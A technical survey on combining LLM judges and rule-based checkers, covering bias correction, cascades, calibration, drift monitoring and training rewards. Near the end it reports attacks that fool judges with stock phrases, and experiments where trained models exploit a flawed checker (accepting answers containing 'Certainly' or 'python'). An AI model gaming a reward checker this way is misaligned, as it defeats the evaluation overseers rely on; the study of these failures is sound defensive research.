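The experiments on real data used six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and estimated all parameters without labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

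| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80 | 82 | 88 | 90 |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69 | 72 | 77 | 79 |
| Correctness of a summary | 60 | 61 | 64 | 68 |

When a hidden factor has a weak effect, the verdicts approximately follow an Ising model in which the coupling between two scorers is the product of their loadings. A factor model needs only one loading per scorer, so it is easier to estimate when one cause, such as length, affects many scorers. Ising models suit irregular links between particular pairs. Balasubramanian and colleagues advise starting with the independence assumption, trying hidden factors if the correlations seem general, and using an Ising model if particular pairs stand out or their agreement depends on the label.

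Plain majority vote is sometimes enough. Hossain and colleagues built one filter for errors shared by most judges and another for errors shared by a subgroup, then trained a selector to choose among the two filters and two kinds of vote. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, the selector chose plain majority vote every time.

### Regression on a known cause

If length is the suspected confounder, a statistical model can include it directly, without having to estimate hidden factors. The best-known example is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which corrects a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. On the original benchmark, developers could raise their model's win rate just by making its answers longer.

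As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length:

log-odds of a win = model term + instruction term + length term.

Setting the length term to zero then gives the win rate expected if both answers were equally long. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, a log-odds of 0.41, and the extra length of its answers typically adds 0.60 to the log-odds. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.19 and the win rate is about 45%. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

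This is much easier to fit and explain than CARE, but it corrects only for the causes someone thought to include. It can also remove real quality. Suppose the judge's score in the opening example is still *Q* + *C* + noise, but length and quality have a correlation of 0.5 and the length is known exactly. Regressing the judge's score on length gives a slope of 1.5, of which 1 is bias and 0.5 reflects the better quality of longer answers. Subtracting the full slope times length leaves 0.44 of quality's variance unexplained, compared with 0.31 for the uncorrected judge and 0.20 when only the bias is subtracted.

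Fitting the weights of the judge's score and the length to human labels, as described earlier, avoids this problem and leaves 0.19 unexplained if there are enough labels.

### Rewrites that change only the confounder

Rewrites like those used to audit scorers can also separate bias from quality. *VoirDire* has the same judges score an answer before and after a change, such as added formatting or a swap in the order of two answers. The differences show how each change affects the whole panel's scores.

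In the opening example, padding an answer by one unit of length raises both the judge's score and the counter's by 1, so subtracting the counter's score from the judge's removes the length bias. The difference leaves 0.26 of the variance in quality unexplained, only slightly more than the 0.25 left by the best weights, and finding this combination takes no labels.

With many scorers and several kinds of rewrite, Shin and Sala multiply the score changes of every pair of judges and average the products in a matrix *G*. They first shrink the parts of the scores that respond most to the rewrites. They then choose the weights **w** that maximise

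variance of the combined score / ( **w**ᵀ*G***w** + ρ‖**w**‖² ).

The numerator favours weights that distinguish between outputs. The first term in the denominator penalises sensitivity to the rewrites, and the second discourages extreme weights.

The method had the best result on 11 of 12 datasets. On Yelp, its error was 0.508, compared with 0.694 for CARE-SVD. On Chatbot Arena, it was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.6% for CARE-Tensor. The exception was CivilComments, where CARE-SVD scored 74.7% and the method scored 73.9%. Shin and Sala used labelled validation data to select the kinds of rewrite and two settings, so these results depended on some labels.

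Rewrites reveal only the biases they are designed to trigger. If a rewrite makes an answer worse, the method learns to ignore part of the answer's quality. This is a real risk here because an eight-billion-parameter language model wrote some of the rewrites and only automatic checks screened them. Every LLM judge in the panel must also score each rewrite, whereas rule-based scorers can process thousands with very little compute.

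## Choosing which scorers to use and in what order

Adding a rule-based scorer can make the combined score worse, even though the scorer costs almost nothing to run. If the error rates were known exactly, adding a scorer would do no harm, because the aggregation model could give a useless one a weight of zero. In practice the weights are only estimates, so developers have to decide which scorers to include. The order matters too, because a rule-based scorer's verdict can make an expensive call to an LLM judge unnecessary.

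### Accuracy alone is a poor guide

The simplest way to choose scorers is to keep those that are most accurate on labelled outputs, but this works badly when scorers make the same errors. Suppose a team must pick three programs from a pool of five. Three are near-copies of a program that is right 70% of the time, and the other two are unrelated programs that are each right 65% of the time. Picking by accuracy selects the three copies, which vote together and so are still right 70% of the time. A majority vote of one copy and the two unrelated programs is right 74% of the time if their errors are independent.

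Ranking by accuracy would also exclude the length counter from the previous section, although subtracting it made a length-biased judge's score much more accurate.

*Greedy selection* deals with both problems by testing each candidate alongside the scorers already in the panel. At each step, it adds the candidate that most reduces the error on labelled validation data. It can still miss two scorers that help only as a pair, because neither reduces the error when added without the other.

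### Thirty programs on FeedbackQA

Zhao and colleagues used greedy selection to add rule-based scorers to CARE, their method for separating quality from shared biases. They started with ten LLM judges and a pool of 30 programs that GPT-4o had written to assess qualities such as structure, readability, safety, relevance and factuality. They measured error on a validation set of 10% of the training data and stopped after four consecutive steps failed to lower it. CARE did best with eight programs. The selected programs included the three flawed ones from the first section, so a program with obvious faults can still be worth including in a panel.

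With the eight programs, CARE's error was 15.2% lower than majority vote's and 11.1% lower than that of a similar model without confounders. These figures compare ways of combining the scores and don't measure what the programs added, because the other methods could use programs too.

The paper plots the error after each addition but doesn't state the programs' total effect as a number. Its results without programs allow a rough estimate:

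| FeedbackQA | CARE's error | Other method's error | CARE's lead without programs | CARE's lead with programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.730 | 0.822 | 11.2% | 15.2% |
| Model without confounders | 0.730 | 0.875 | 16.6% | 11.1% |

CARE had most of its lead over majority vote before any programs were added. Its lead over the model without confounders shrank once they were added, so the programs apparently helped that model more than they helped CARE. If majority vote's error stayed at 0.822, a lead of 15.2% would put CARE's error at about 0.697, and the programs would have reduced it by 4.5%, a modest but inexpensive gain.

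Selection also needed human ratings, and it reused the same ones many times. Eight successful additions followed by four unsuccessful ones would mean comparing 294 panels on the same validation data. With that many comparisons, some programs will look useful by luck. If 30 programs are all useless and the measured effect of each on the error is typically off by 0.01, the best of them will still appear to reduce the error by about 0.02. The validation error therefore understates the final panel's true error, and a team should measure that panel on labels that were not used in the selection.

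### The same idea on other datasets

FeedbackQA was a favourable choice. *Quantifying and Exploiting Latent Structure in Machine Learning* (Zhao, 2025), the doctoral dissertation of CARE's first author, contains an earlier version of the work and reports adding ten programs to the LLM judges on three datasets. The table gives the average error before and after adding the programs.

| Dataset | Plain average | Model without confounders | CARE |
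|---|---|---|---|
| FeedbackQA | 0.849 → 0.813 | 0.905 → 0.818 | 0.787 → 0.758 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.982 → 1.101 | 0.985 → 0.999 | 0.974 → 0.980 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.686 → 1.037 | 0.679 → 0.953 | 0.638 → 0.735 |

Adding the programs lowered CARE's error by 3.6% on FeedbackQA, close to the estimate above, but raised it slightly on HelpSteer2 and by 15% on UltraFeedback. The plain average's error rose by half on UltraFeedback, so modelling confounders limited the damage. Leaving the programs out would have been better, though. Zhao then ran the greedy selection experiment on FeedbackQA because programs had helped most there.

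The programs probably failed for different reasons on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. On HelpSteer2, they barely correlated with the human ratings. A program that compares the meaning of the question and answer had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the ratings on FeedbackQA but only 0.04 on HelpSteer2. On UltraFeedback, including the programs made the plain average slightly better at ranking answers (from 0.362 to 0.373) but greatly increased its error. This suggests that much of the harm came from scores on the wrong scale, which a calibration set could correct.

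A team should also compare any panel of scorers with its best single member. On FeedbackQA, Gemma-3-4B alone had an error of 0.758, the same as CARE with all the judges and programs. CARE ranked the answers somewhat better, with a rank correlation of 0.480 compared with 0.454 for Gemma. A team needs labels to identify the best judge, but it also needs them to select programs.

### Selecting a committee from 80 programs

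PAJAMA keeps the most accurate programs instead of testing combinations. For the 2026 version, Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 programs for each dataset, guided by ten rubrics and ten labelled examples. They used a text-similarity check to remove programs that closely resembled others, then discarded those that were right less than half the time on the validation set and kept the most accurate of the rest.

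The table shows the results on pairs of answers, in percent. OLMo-2-13B is an open model with 13 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Source of the correct answers | Programs kept | Programs | OLMo-2-13B | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 21 | 81.1 | 85.7 | 95.1 |
| PandaLM | People | 14 | 70.4 | 75.2 | 82.6 |
| MultiPref | People | 16 | 72.2 | 58.8 | 68.4 |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 8 | 88.8 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
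| Preference-700K | People and models | 15 | 67.8 | 66.3 | 72.1 |
| Average | | | 78.11 | 79.70 | 85.72 |

The averages give more weight to the larger datasets. With equal weights, the programs would score 76.1% and GPT-5 82.9%. On JudgeLM and Prometheus, the "correct" answer is the one GPT-4 preferred, so accuracy there means agreement with another language model. The programs were 12 points behind GPT-5 on one of the two datasets with human labels and four points ahead on the other.

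GPT-4.1 was more accurate than GPT-5, averaging 87.7%. Qwen2.5-14B scored within a tenth of a point of GPT-4.1, and Gemma-3-4B reached 84.1% with only four billion parameters. The programs' main advantage is speed. They judged 439 pairs a second on a CPU, while Gemma-3-4B judged 30 and OLMo-2-13B judged nine on a GPU.

These pairs were also easier to judge than typical ones. Huang and colleagues removed ties, close calls, and all prompts about mathematics and coding. For those two subjects, they recommend checkers that run code or compare answers symbolically.

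### Labels and money

A few dozen labels are too few to rank 80 similar programs reliably. With 25 labels, the measured accuracy of a program that is right 65% of the time would typically be off by nearly ten points, compared with two points for 500 labels. Huang and colleagues conclude that a few dozen examples are enough, because accuracy barely changed when they used only 5% of the validation set, or 25 pairs for most datasets. However, their test appears to vary only the data for estimating the programs' weights from their agreement, which doesn't need labels. The thresholds and the choice of programs still came from the full set.

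Writing 80 programs cost $7.21 for Prometheus, while having GPT-4 label 20,000 pairs cost $363.97, or 1.8 cents each. The programs became cheaper than GPT-4 after about 400 pairs, or about 900 if GPT-4 also had to label the 500 validation pairs. GPT-4 is an old and expensive model, so the saving would be smaller today. With a judge at a tenth of the price, the 900 would rise to about 4,500. For a small evaluation, it is simpler to call the judge on everything.

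The verdicts can also serve as training data. Huang and colleagues trained a small reward model on the programs' labels for 20,000 Prometheus pairs and another on GPT-4's labels. On new Prometheus pairs, the model trained on the programs' labels was 92.2% accurate and the other was 97.2% accurate. On RewardBench, a separate benchmark, they scored 56.7% and 55.0%. Guessing would get 50%, so neither model had learned much that carried over.

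### Sending uncertain pairs to an LLM judge

A team can run the programs on everything and call the LLM judge only when the programs' result is uncertain. Huang and colleagues tested two measures of this uncertainty. *Vote variance* is high when the programs disagree. The *aggregator posterior* is the probability that the aggregation model assigns to the first answer, and a value near 50% indicates uncertainty.

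The variance of the votes and the posterior can rank the same pairs differently by uncertainty. Suppose one program is right 80% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. If the strong program and one weak program outvote the other weak one, the log-odds rule gives their answer an 80% chance of being better. If the two weak programs outvote the strong one, the strong program's answer has a 64% chance. The votes split two to one in both cases, so their variance is the same, but the posterior is less certain in the second case.

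Calling the judge improves accuracy only where the judge is right more often than the programs. If the judge is right 75% of the time on such pairs, replacing a program verdict that is 64% likely to be right gains 11 percentage points, while replacing one that is 90% likely to be right loses 15. Extra calls can therefore lower accuracy as well as take more time.

This explains how a combination can be more accurate than either of its parts. OLMo-2-7B alone was right 75.0% of the time, and the programs alone were right 78.1% of the time. With OLMo as the judge and the posterior as the signal, accuracy was five points higher than with OLMo alone, or about 80%, at 2.9 times the throughput. The combination was about two points more accurate than the programs alone, but roughly nine times slower. The published speeds imply that about 30% of the pairs went to the judge.

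The combination with Qwen2.5-3B is better evidence that programs and judges complement each other, because the programs and Qwen were about equally accurate. Qwen alone was right 78.7% of the time, and the combination was 2.6 points more accurate, with 2.2 times the throughput.

Both signals also worked better than choosing pairs for the judge at random or by the length of the query or answers. Across twelve open judges, the best accuracy at any given speed was higher with the programs than without them. Huang and colleagues got these results by trying many thresholds and plotting accuracy against speed. A team would have to choose its threshold in advance, preferably using labelled validation data, and might do slightly worse.

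The signals can't reveal mistakes that all the programs share. If every program in a committee favours the longer answer, the votes are unanimous and the posterior is close to 100%, so the judge never receives the pair. Programs with different biases therefore improve both the votes and the routing.

### A cascade with one check and one judge

For pass/fail scorers, a team can set up a *cascade* by deciding in advance which of a program's verdicts to accept and which to send on. One example combines the earlier keyword check (sensitivity 0.55, specificity 0.98) with the LLM judge (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70). It assumes that half of the outputs are good and that the two scorers' errors are independent.

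For example, given 1,000 good outputs and 1,000 bad ones, the check passes 550 of the good and 20 of the bad. The cascade accepts all 570 without calling the judge, which saves 28.5% of the calls. The other 1,430 outputs, of which 450 are good, go to the judge. It passes 405 of the good and rejects 686 of the 980 bad. The cascade is therefore right on 550 + 405 + 686 = 1,641 outputs, or 82%, compared with 1,600, or 80%, for the judge alone.

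Sending the check's passes to the judge instead, and accepting its rejections, gives a very different result.

| Method | Judge calls | Good outputs passed | Bad outputs passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 0% | 55.0% | 2.0% | 76.5% |
| Judge alone | 100% | 90.0% | 30.0% | 80.0% |
| Accept passes, send rejections to the judge | 71.5% | 95.5% | 31.4% | 82.1% |
| Accept rejections, send passes to the judge | 28.5% | 49.5% | 0.6% | 74.5% |
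| Run both on everything and use the log-odds rule | 100% | 95.5% | 31.4% | 82.1% |

Sending outputs that pass the check to the judge is worse than not using the judge at all. These outputs are already 96.5% likely to be good, and the judge rejects 55 good ones and catches 14 bad ones.

The cascade that accepts every output the check passes makes the same decisions as the full log-odds rule. An output that passes the check is still 80% likely to be good even if the judge rejects it, so running the judge on it can't change the decision.

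If the team uses several programs, it can add up their weights before running the judge. A pass from this judge triples the odds that an output is good, and a rejection divides them by seven. The judge can therefore change the decision only if the programs' combined weights give a probability between 25% and 87.5%.

The accuracy gain depends on the check and the judge making independent errors, but most of the benefit of fewer judge calls doesn't. If the judge would also have passed all 570 outputs that the check passed, the cascade makes the same decisions as the judge alone with 28.5% fewer calls. In the worst case, the judge would have passed the 550 good outputs and rejected the 20 bad ones, so the cascade makes 20 more mistakes than the judge alone and loses one percentage point of accuracy. A high specificity therefore makes it fairly safe to accept the check's passes even when nobody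 knows how its errors relate to the judge's.

### Which verdicts to escalate

The general rule is to accept the type of verdict, pass or reject, that the check gets right reliably and send the other type to the judge. With equal numbers of good and bad outputs, the check's passes are right 96.5% of the time and its rejections only 68.5%, so the rejections should go to the judge.

This can reverse when good outputs are rare. If one output in ten is good, a pass from the same check is right 75% of the time, while a rejection is right 95% of the time. The team should then treat rejections as final and send passes to the judge. This requires judge calls on only 7.3% of the outputs and is right 94.4% of the time. A team that kept the cascade designed for equal numbers of good and bad outputs would be right 71% of the time, slightly less often than the judge alone.

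The table gives the best choice for this check and judge at each share of good outputs, assuming a wrong pass and a wrong rejection are equally bad.

| Share of good outputs | When the check passes | When the check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 20% | Ask the judge | Reject |
| 20% to 42% | Accept | Reject |
| 42% to 94% | Accept | Ask the judge |

Between 20% and 42%, the judge's verdict can't change any decision, so the check alone is as accurate as both together. A team using one cascade to compare a strong model with a weak one may therefore need different rules for each, or prefer to run both scorers on everything.

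The harm done by each kind of mistake also matters. If a team is filtering training data and a bad example does nine times as much harm as losing a good one, the team should accept only outputs that are at least 90% likely to be good. With equal numbers of good and bad outputs, only outputs that pass both scorers meet that threshold, so the check's rejections are final and its passes go to the judge. This cascade has the lower accuracy in the earlier table, but it lets through only 0.6% of the bad outputs.

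When a check's rejections go to a judge, the judge receives mostly bad outputs, so it needs to be good at rejecting them. The judges that Jain and colleagues tested were poor at this, including some with high Elo ratings, which rank models by how often people prefer their answers. A model's general reputation is therefore not enough reason to choose it as the judge.

When programs compare two answers in random order, a verdict for the first answer is as reliable as one for the second. PAJAMA therefore escalates comparisons based on confidence in the verdict, regardless of which answer won.

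### Rules first in mathematics

Checkers of mathematical answers suit a cascade because, as the earlier audits showed, they seldom accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang and colleagues (a different group from PAJAMA's) built a *hybrid verifier* in which Math-Verify checks every answer first and a language model rechecks only those that Math-Verify rejects. They tested it on a strong reasoning model's answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. The small model in the table is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was not specially trained to check answers. General-verifier is the same size but was trained for this task.

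| Verifier | Sensitivity, average | Sensitivity, hardest dataset | Precision, average | Precision, hardest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 92.9% | 87.7% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| Small model alone | 76.1% | 72.1% | 97.5% | 94.8% |
| Rule, then small model | 95.7% | 90.3% | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| General-verifier alone | 97.2% | 95.8% | 99.1% | 98.0% |
| Rule, then general-verifier | 98.8% | 97.6% | 99.1% | 98.0% |

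Adding the small model raised average sensitivity by about three points, although the model alone was much worse than the rule. Small models sometimes reason too much about simple cases and reject answers that plainly match, but the hybrid never passes those cases to the small model.

Huang and colleagues describe the hybrid as keeping precision above 98%, which is true of most combinations but not on the hardest dataset, where adding the small model raised the share of wrong answers among all passes from 1.2% to 4.6%. Most passes still came from the rule, so overall precision doesn't show how unreliable the models' own passes were. When the small model passed answers that the rule had rejected on this dataset, only 52% of them were right, compared with 86% for general-verifier.

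Giving a second opinion on rejected answers is difficult because few of them are correct. Random guesses on these answers had a precision of 7% to 24%, depending on the dataset, so roughly that share must have been correct. At 18%, the figure for the hardest dataset, the LLM judge from the cascade example would pass about 16 correct answers and 25 wrong ones out of every 100 rejected answers. Most of the answers it passed would be wrong, although the same judge improved the cascade when half of all outputs were good.

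A verifier that works well on one dataset may not work well on another. On the hard-to-check problems that Tao and colleagues picked, general-verifier accepted only 49.5% of the correct answers, along with 6.3% of the wrong ones. The best rule accepted more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

The hybrid was also practical as a reward signal. Huang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model once with the rule alone and once with the rule followed by the small model. The second run took 25.7% longer and raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. Running the rule first saves fewer model calls outside mathematics. If half of all answers are correct, a rule with a sensitivity of 93% settles about 46% of all answers without a model call. On the general science questions, where Math-Verify's sensitivity was 47%, it would settle only about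 24%.

Tao and colleagues combined a rule and a reward model differently in HERO, a training method that runs both on every answer but gives the rule priority. HERO rescales the reward model's scores separately for the answers the rule rejects and those it passes. With one possible setting, rejected answers get a reward between −0.1 and 0.1 and passed ones between 0.9 and 1.1. The reward model can then rank answers within each group but can't place a rejected answer above a passed one.

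This saves no model calls, and a correct answer that fails the rule still gets a low reward. But it provides a training signal even when every answer to a question fails the rule, because some failures score higher than others. On problems that are hard to check, a model trained with HERO scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 for the rule alone and 54.6 for the reward model alone. HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely, so the rule's priority may account for only part of the gain.

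## Checking the combined score and keeping it valid

A team should test a combined score on human labels that it has not used to fit the weights, set the thresholds or select the programs. One successful test is not enough, because the scorers' error rates change when the outputs or the judges change.

### The acceptance test

The combined score should beat three simpler alternatives on the same held-out outputs.

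| Alternative | What to do if the combined score is no better |
|---|---|
| The best single scorer | Use that scorer alone |
| A plain average or majority vote | Use equal weights |
| The same model, refitted without the rule-based scorers | Drop the programs |

The team should use the fitting labels to pick the best single scorer, because if it picked the best of ten on the test labels, that scorer's result would be partly luck. The plain average is a strong baseline. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it was more accurate than CARE-SVD on three of the six datasets with two possible answers, by 2.7 to 9.1 percentage points.

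Comparing two scores output by output can reveal small differences in accuracy. In the running example with equal numbers of good and bad outputs, the keyword check and the LLM judge together are right 82% of the time, and the judge alone is right 80% of the time. On 500 outputs, each figure has a margin of error of more than three points, so the gap could be due to chance. But the two decisions differ only when the check passes an output and the judge rejects it, which happens about 17 times in 500, and the combined score is right about 14 of those times. If the two were equally accurate, a split that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. This comparison, known as McNemar's test, needs labels only for the outputs on which the decisions differ, while the remaining checks need a random sample.

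The next check is to split the results by features such as length. Suppose 400 of the 500 outputs are short and 100 are long.

| | Short | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 85% | 70% | 82% |
| LLM judge alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The combined score is more accurate than the judge overall but much less accurate on long answers. If half of the next model's answers are long, the combined score's accuracy will fall to 77.5%, while the judge's will stay at 80%.

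Finally, the probabilities should match the labels. Among outputs with a reported probability near 90%, about 90% should be labelled good. If someone adds an exact copy of the LLM judge to a panel that contains only that judge, and the model treats the two as independent, it counts the same evidence twice and its probabilities can become too extreme.

| Verdict | Share of outputs | Reported probability | Actual share good |
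|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Both fail | 40% | 2% | 12.5% |

Accuracy is still 80% because the copy changes no decisions, so testing accuracy alone would miss the problem. The problem does harm when the team uses the probabilities. If a filter were set to accept only outputs that are at least 90% likely to be good, a quarter of the outputs it accepted would be bad.

Fitting a logistic regression of the labels on the reported log-odds measures and corrects the problem. A slope below 1 means the model is overconfident. Here the slope is 0.5, and halving the log-odds gives exactly 75% and 12.5%.

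### Failures and their remedies

A combined score that fails the test often has one of these five faults.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model mistakes a confounder for quality | The score follows length, say, much more closely than the labels do | Choose the quality factor with human ratings, or remove some of the scorers that measure the confounder |
| The model swaps good and bad | Accuracy is far below 50% | Reverse the score, then fix its direction with a scorer known to beat chance |
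| Near-duplicate programs count as separate evidence | Probabilities are too extreme, and the programs make the same mistakes | Merge the duplicates or model their errors jointly |
| The team fitted the weights to too few labels | Weights change greatly, or change sign, when refitted on random subsets | Use fewer scorers, penalise large weights or use equal weights |
| A bias correction removes real quality | People rate long answers higher than the model predicts | Fit the size of the correction to human labels |

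Because programs are easy to add, a team can easily mistake a confounder for quality. In the earlier example of CARE, with four LLM judges and two length programs, the strongest direction left 0.47 of quality's variance unexplained. If the team adds eight more length programs, the strongest direction becomes mostly length, with which it has a correlation of 0.93, and it leaves 0.94 of quality's variance unexplained. The second direction leaves only 0.27 unexplained. With a few dozen human ratings, the team could tell which direction to use, since the first has a correlation of 0.25 with quality and the second 0.85.

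This happened in the simulation described earlier, in which most scorers responded only to the confounder and CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance. Zhao and colleagues ran it 25 times with 3,000 outputs each. The scores had a standard deviation of only 0.1 around their expected values, so noise was not the cause. The method was estimating the wrong quantity, so more data would not have helped.

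In a companion simulation, the confounder pushed two groups of scorers in opposite directions while a third group responded mainly to quality. CARE-SVD remained accurate even at the confounder's full strength, although plain averages and majority votes became much less accurate. A strong confounder therefore makes the method fail only when it dominates the pattern the scorers share.

A swap of good and bad is easier to detect. A score that is right 80% of the time has only a 0.3% chance of getting ten or fewer of 20 labelled outputs right, so 20 labels are usually enough to tell it from a reversed score that is right 20% of the time. But an accuracy of 45% probably means that the score contains almost no information, and reversing it won't help.

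Weights are often unstable when the sample is small. With 50 labels, an estimated correlation is typically off by about 0.14. If weights are set by correlation, a scorer whose true correlation with quality is 0.1 would therefore get a negative weight about a quarter of the time.

The team can detect an excessive bias correction by comparing predictions with labels separately for long and short answers. If people rate 70% of long answers as good but the model predicts 55%, the correction for length is too large. If the model predicts 85%, the correction is too small.

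### Answers written to fool the judges

A random sample contains few deliberate attempts to fool the scorers, so the team should test for them separately. Zhao and colleagues tested a panel of LLM judges with six wrong responses, each containing only a symbol or a stock phrase. They gave the judges the correct reference answer with each response.

Majority vote accepted 44% to 67% of the wrong responses, depending on their type, and a data-programming model accepted 50% to 59%. CARE-Tensor accepted none for two types and 37% to 50% for the other four. It averaged 28%, compared with 58% for majority vote, so it helped considerably but still accepted many wrong responses. The test included no correct answers, so a method that rejected everything would have had a perfect result.

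Rule-based scorers are well suited to this problem. A few lines of code that reject any response without an actual answer would probably stop most of these attacks. The acceptance test should include such responses, along with unusually short correct answers to check that the rule does not reject them.

### Why fitted error rates expire

As the earlier audits showed, error rates depend on the outputs being scored, so they can change even if the scorer's code never does.

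Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and judge the solutions without reference answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so harder problems do not explain the drop. The study compared different models rather than following one as it improved, but a team that replaces its model with a stronger one faces the same drop in the share of wrong solutions its judge rejects.

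This is probably because weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models more often make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. A judge that rejects 80% of wrong solutions with surface errors and 10% of other wrong solutions would have a specificity of 0.68 when 83% of wrong solutions have surface errors, but only 0.17 when 10% do.

Using the old error rates would greatly overstate the stronger model's accuracy. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both models and the stronger model is right 80% of the time. The judge passes 92.6% of that model's solutions, and correcting this pass rate with the old specificity of 0.68 gives an estimated accuracy of 96% instead of 80%. Individual passes also become weaker evidence. With an even prior, the chance that a passed solution is right falls from 75% to 53%.

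Sensitivity also depends on how hard the questions are. According to Gupta and Joshi, the verifiers in the same study rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% to the hardest quarter. A harder test set can therefore make a model look worse than it is, even after a correction based on easier questions.

### Replacing an LLM judge

Judges change as well, often because a newer version comes out. Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series as judges. They compared each judge with the next one in its series on three datasets of paired answers, for a total of 18 comparisons. After correction for the number of tests, only two differences were significant, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up. No MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points.

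The effect of an upgrade also depended on the dataset. Going from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest raised accuracy from 46.3% to 67.8% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, but lowered it from 77.9% to 76.9% on PandaLM. The newest MiniMax judge still changed its verdict in 14.7% of pairs when the answers swapped places.

Two judges that show no significant differences may still not be interchangeable in an aggregation model. Suppose the old judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the new judge has the reverse. Both are 80% accurate when half of the outputs are good. But when the keyword check fails an output and the new judge passes it, the output has a 76% probability of being good, while a model fitted to the old judge would still give 58%.

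The software that processes a judge's replies can also affect the score. In an experiment where pairs of judges debated their verdicts, Yang and colleagues saw accuracy rise by up to 31.7 points between the first round and the last. But when the software couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for the first answer, and nobody logged how often this happened. The gain could have come from debate or from fewer unreadable verdicts. A team should save the raw replies and record the exact model version, the prompt, the share of readable verdicts and the rule for unreadable ones.

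### When to relabel and what to monitor

A stored set of labelled outputs is enough to measure the effect of changing a scorer. Measuring the effect of a change in the outputs requires fresh labels, so a reasonable schedule uses both.

| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| A judge, prompt, program or software library changes | Rerun the changed scorer on the stored set and refit the model |
| A new model produces the outputs | Label about 200 of its outputs before relying on the score |
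| New topics, formats or languages appear | Label a separate sample of them |
| Nothing is known to have changed | Label about 50 random outputs a month |
| A monitored statistic moves beyond its usual range | Label a fresh sample immediately |

The number of labelled outputs needed depends on the smallest change worth detecting. Twenty labelled bad outputs would almost certainly be enough to detect a fall in specificity from 0.68 to 0.17. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.70 to 0.60 requires about 170. If only one output in ten is bad, finding that many means labelling about 1,700 random outputs.

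Between rounds of labelling, a team can monitor whether its scorers still imply the same share of good outputs. One scorer's pass rate is not enough, because it also rises when the outputs improve. The earlier correction uses a scorer's sensitivity and specificity to turn its pass rate into an estimated share of good outputs. This estimate should be the same for every scorer as long as the fitted error rates are right. The table applies the correction to the keyword check and the LLM judge.

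| Situation | Check's pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Share implied by check | Share implied by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At calibration, half the outputs are good | 28.5% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Outputs improve to 75% good | 41.8% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Outputs stay the same, but the judge's specificity falls to 0.4 | 28.5% | 75% | 50% | 75% |

The judge's pass rate is 75% in both the second and third rows, but the implied shares disagree only in the third. With 2,000 outputs, random error in the gap between them is typically less than three points. A gap that moves more than about six points from its value at calibration is a good reason to collect fresh labels. Using the gap doesn't require assuming that the scorers err independently, but it doesn't show which scorer has changed. It also misses a change that affects both in the same way, for example if both favour long answers and the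 outputs get longer. Tracking the average length helps to detect that.

With four or more scorers, a team can also monitor the dependence test that Lee and colleagues use in FUSE. A rise in the test's total suggests that some scorers have started to share a bias, while a general improvement in quality should not raise it. There is no established alarm level, so a team would have to find the normal range by calculating the total on many random batches from the calibration period.

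### Using the score as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model typically writes several answers to each question. The training method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If a scorer's errors are random, a wrong answer gets an average reward equal to the false-positive rate, and a right answer gets one minus the false-negative rate. The difference between them is

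1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

Random errors therefore multiply the training signal by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.6 for the LLM judge in the example. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) showed that, in its model of training, errors mainly slow learning when this factor is positive, prevent progress when it is zero, and make wrong answers take over when the factor is negative.

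Real training runs follow this only roughly. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Rad and colleagues, models with a factor of 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances. Without errors, the score was 20.8. Gupta and Joshi also cite a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although the factor was still 0.4.

Systematic errors can be much worse, because the model can learn to trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They started with an exact checker and added one type of error at a time. The table shows percent accuracy on 500 new problems.

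| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

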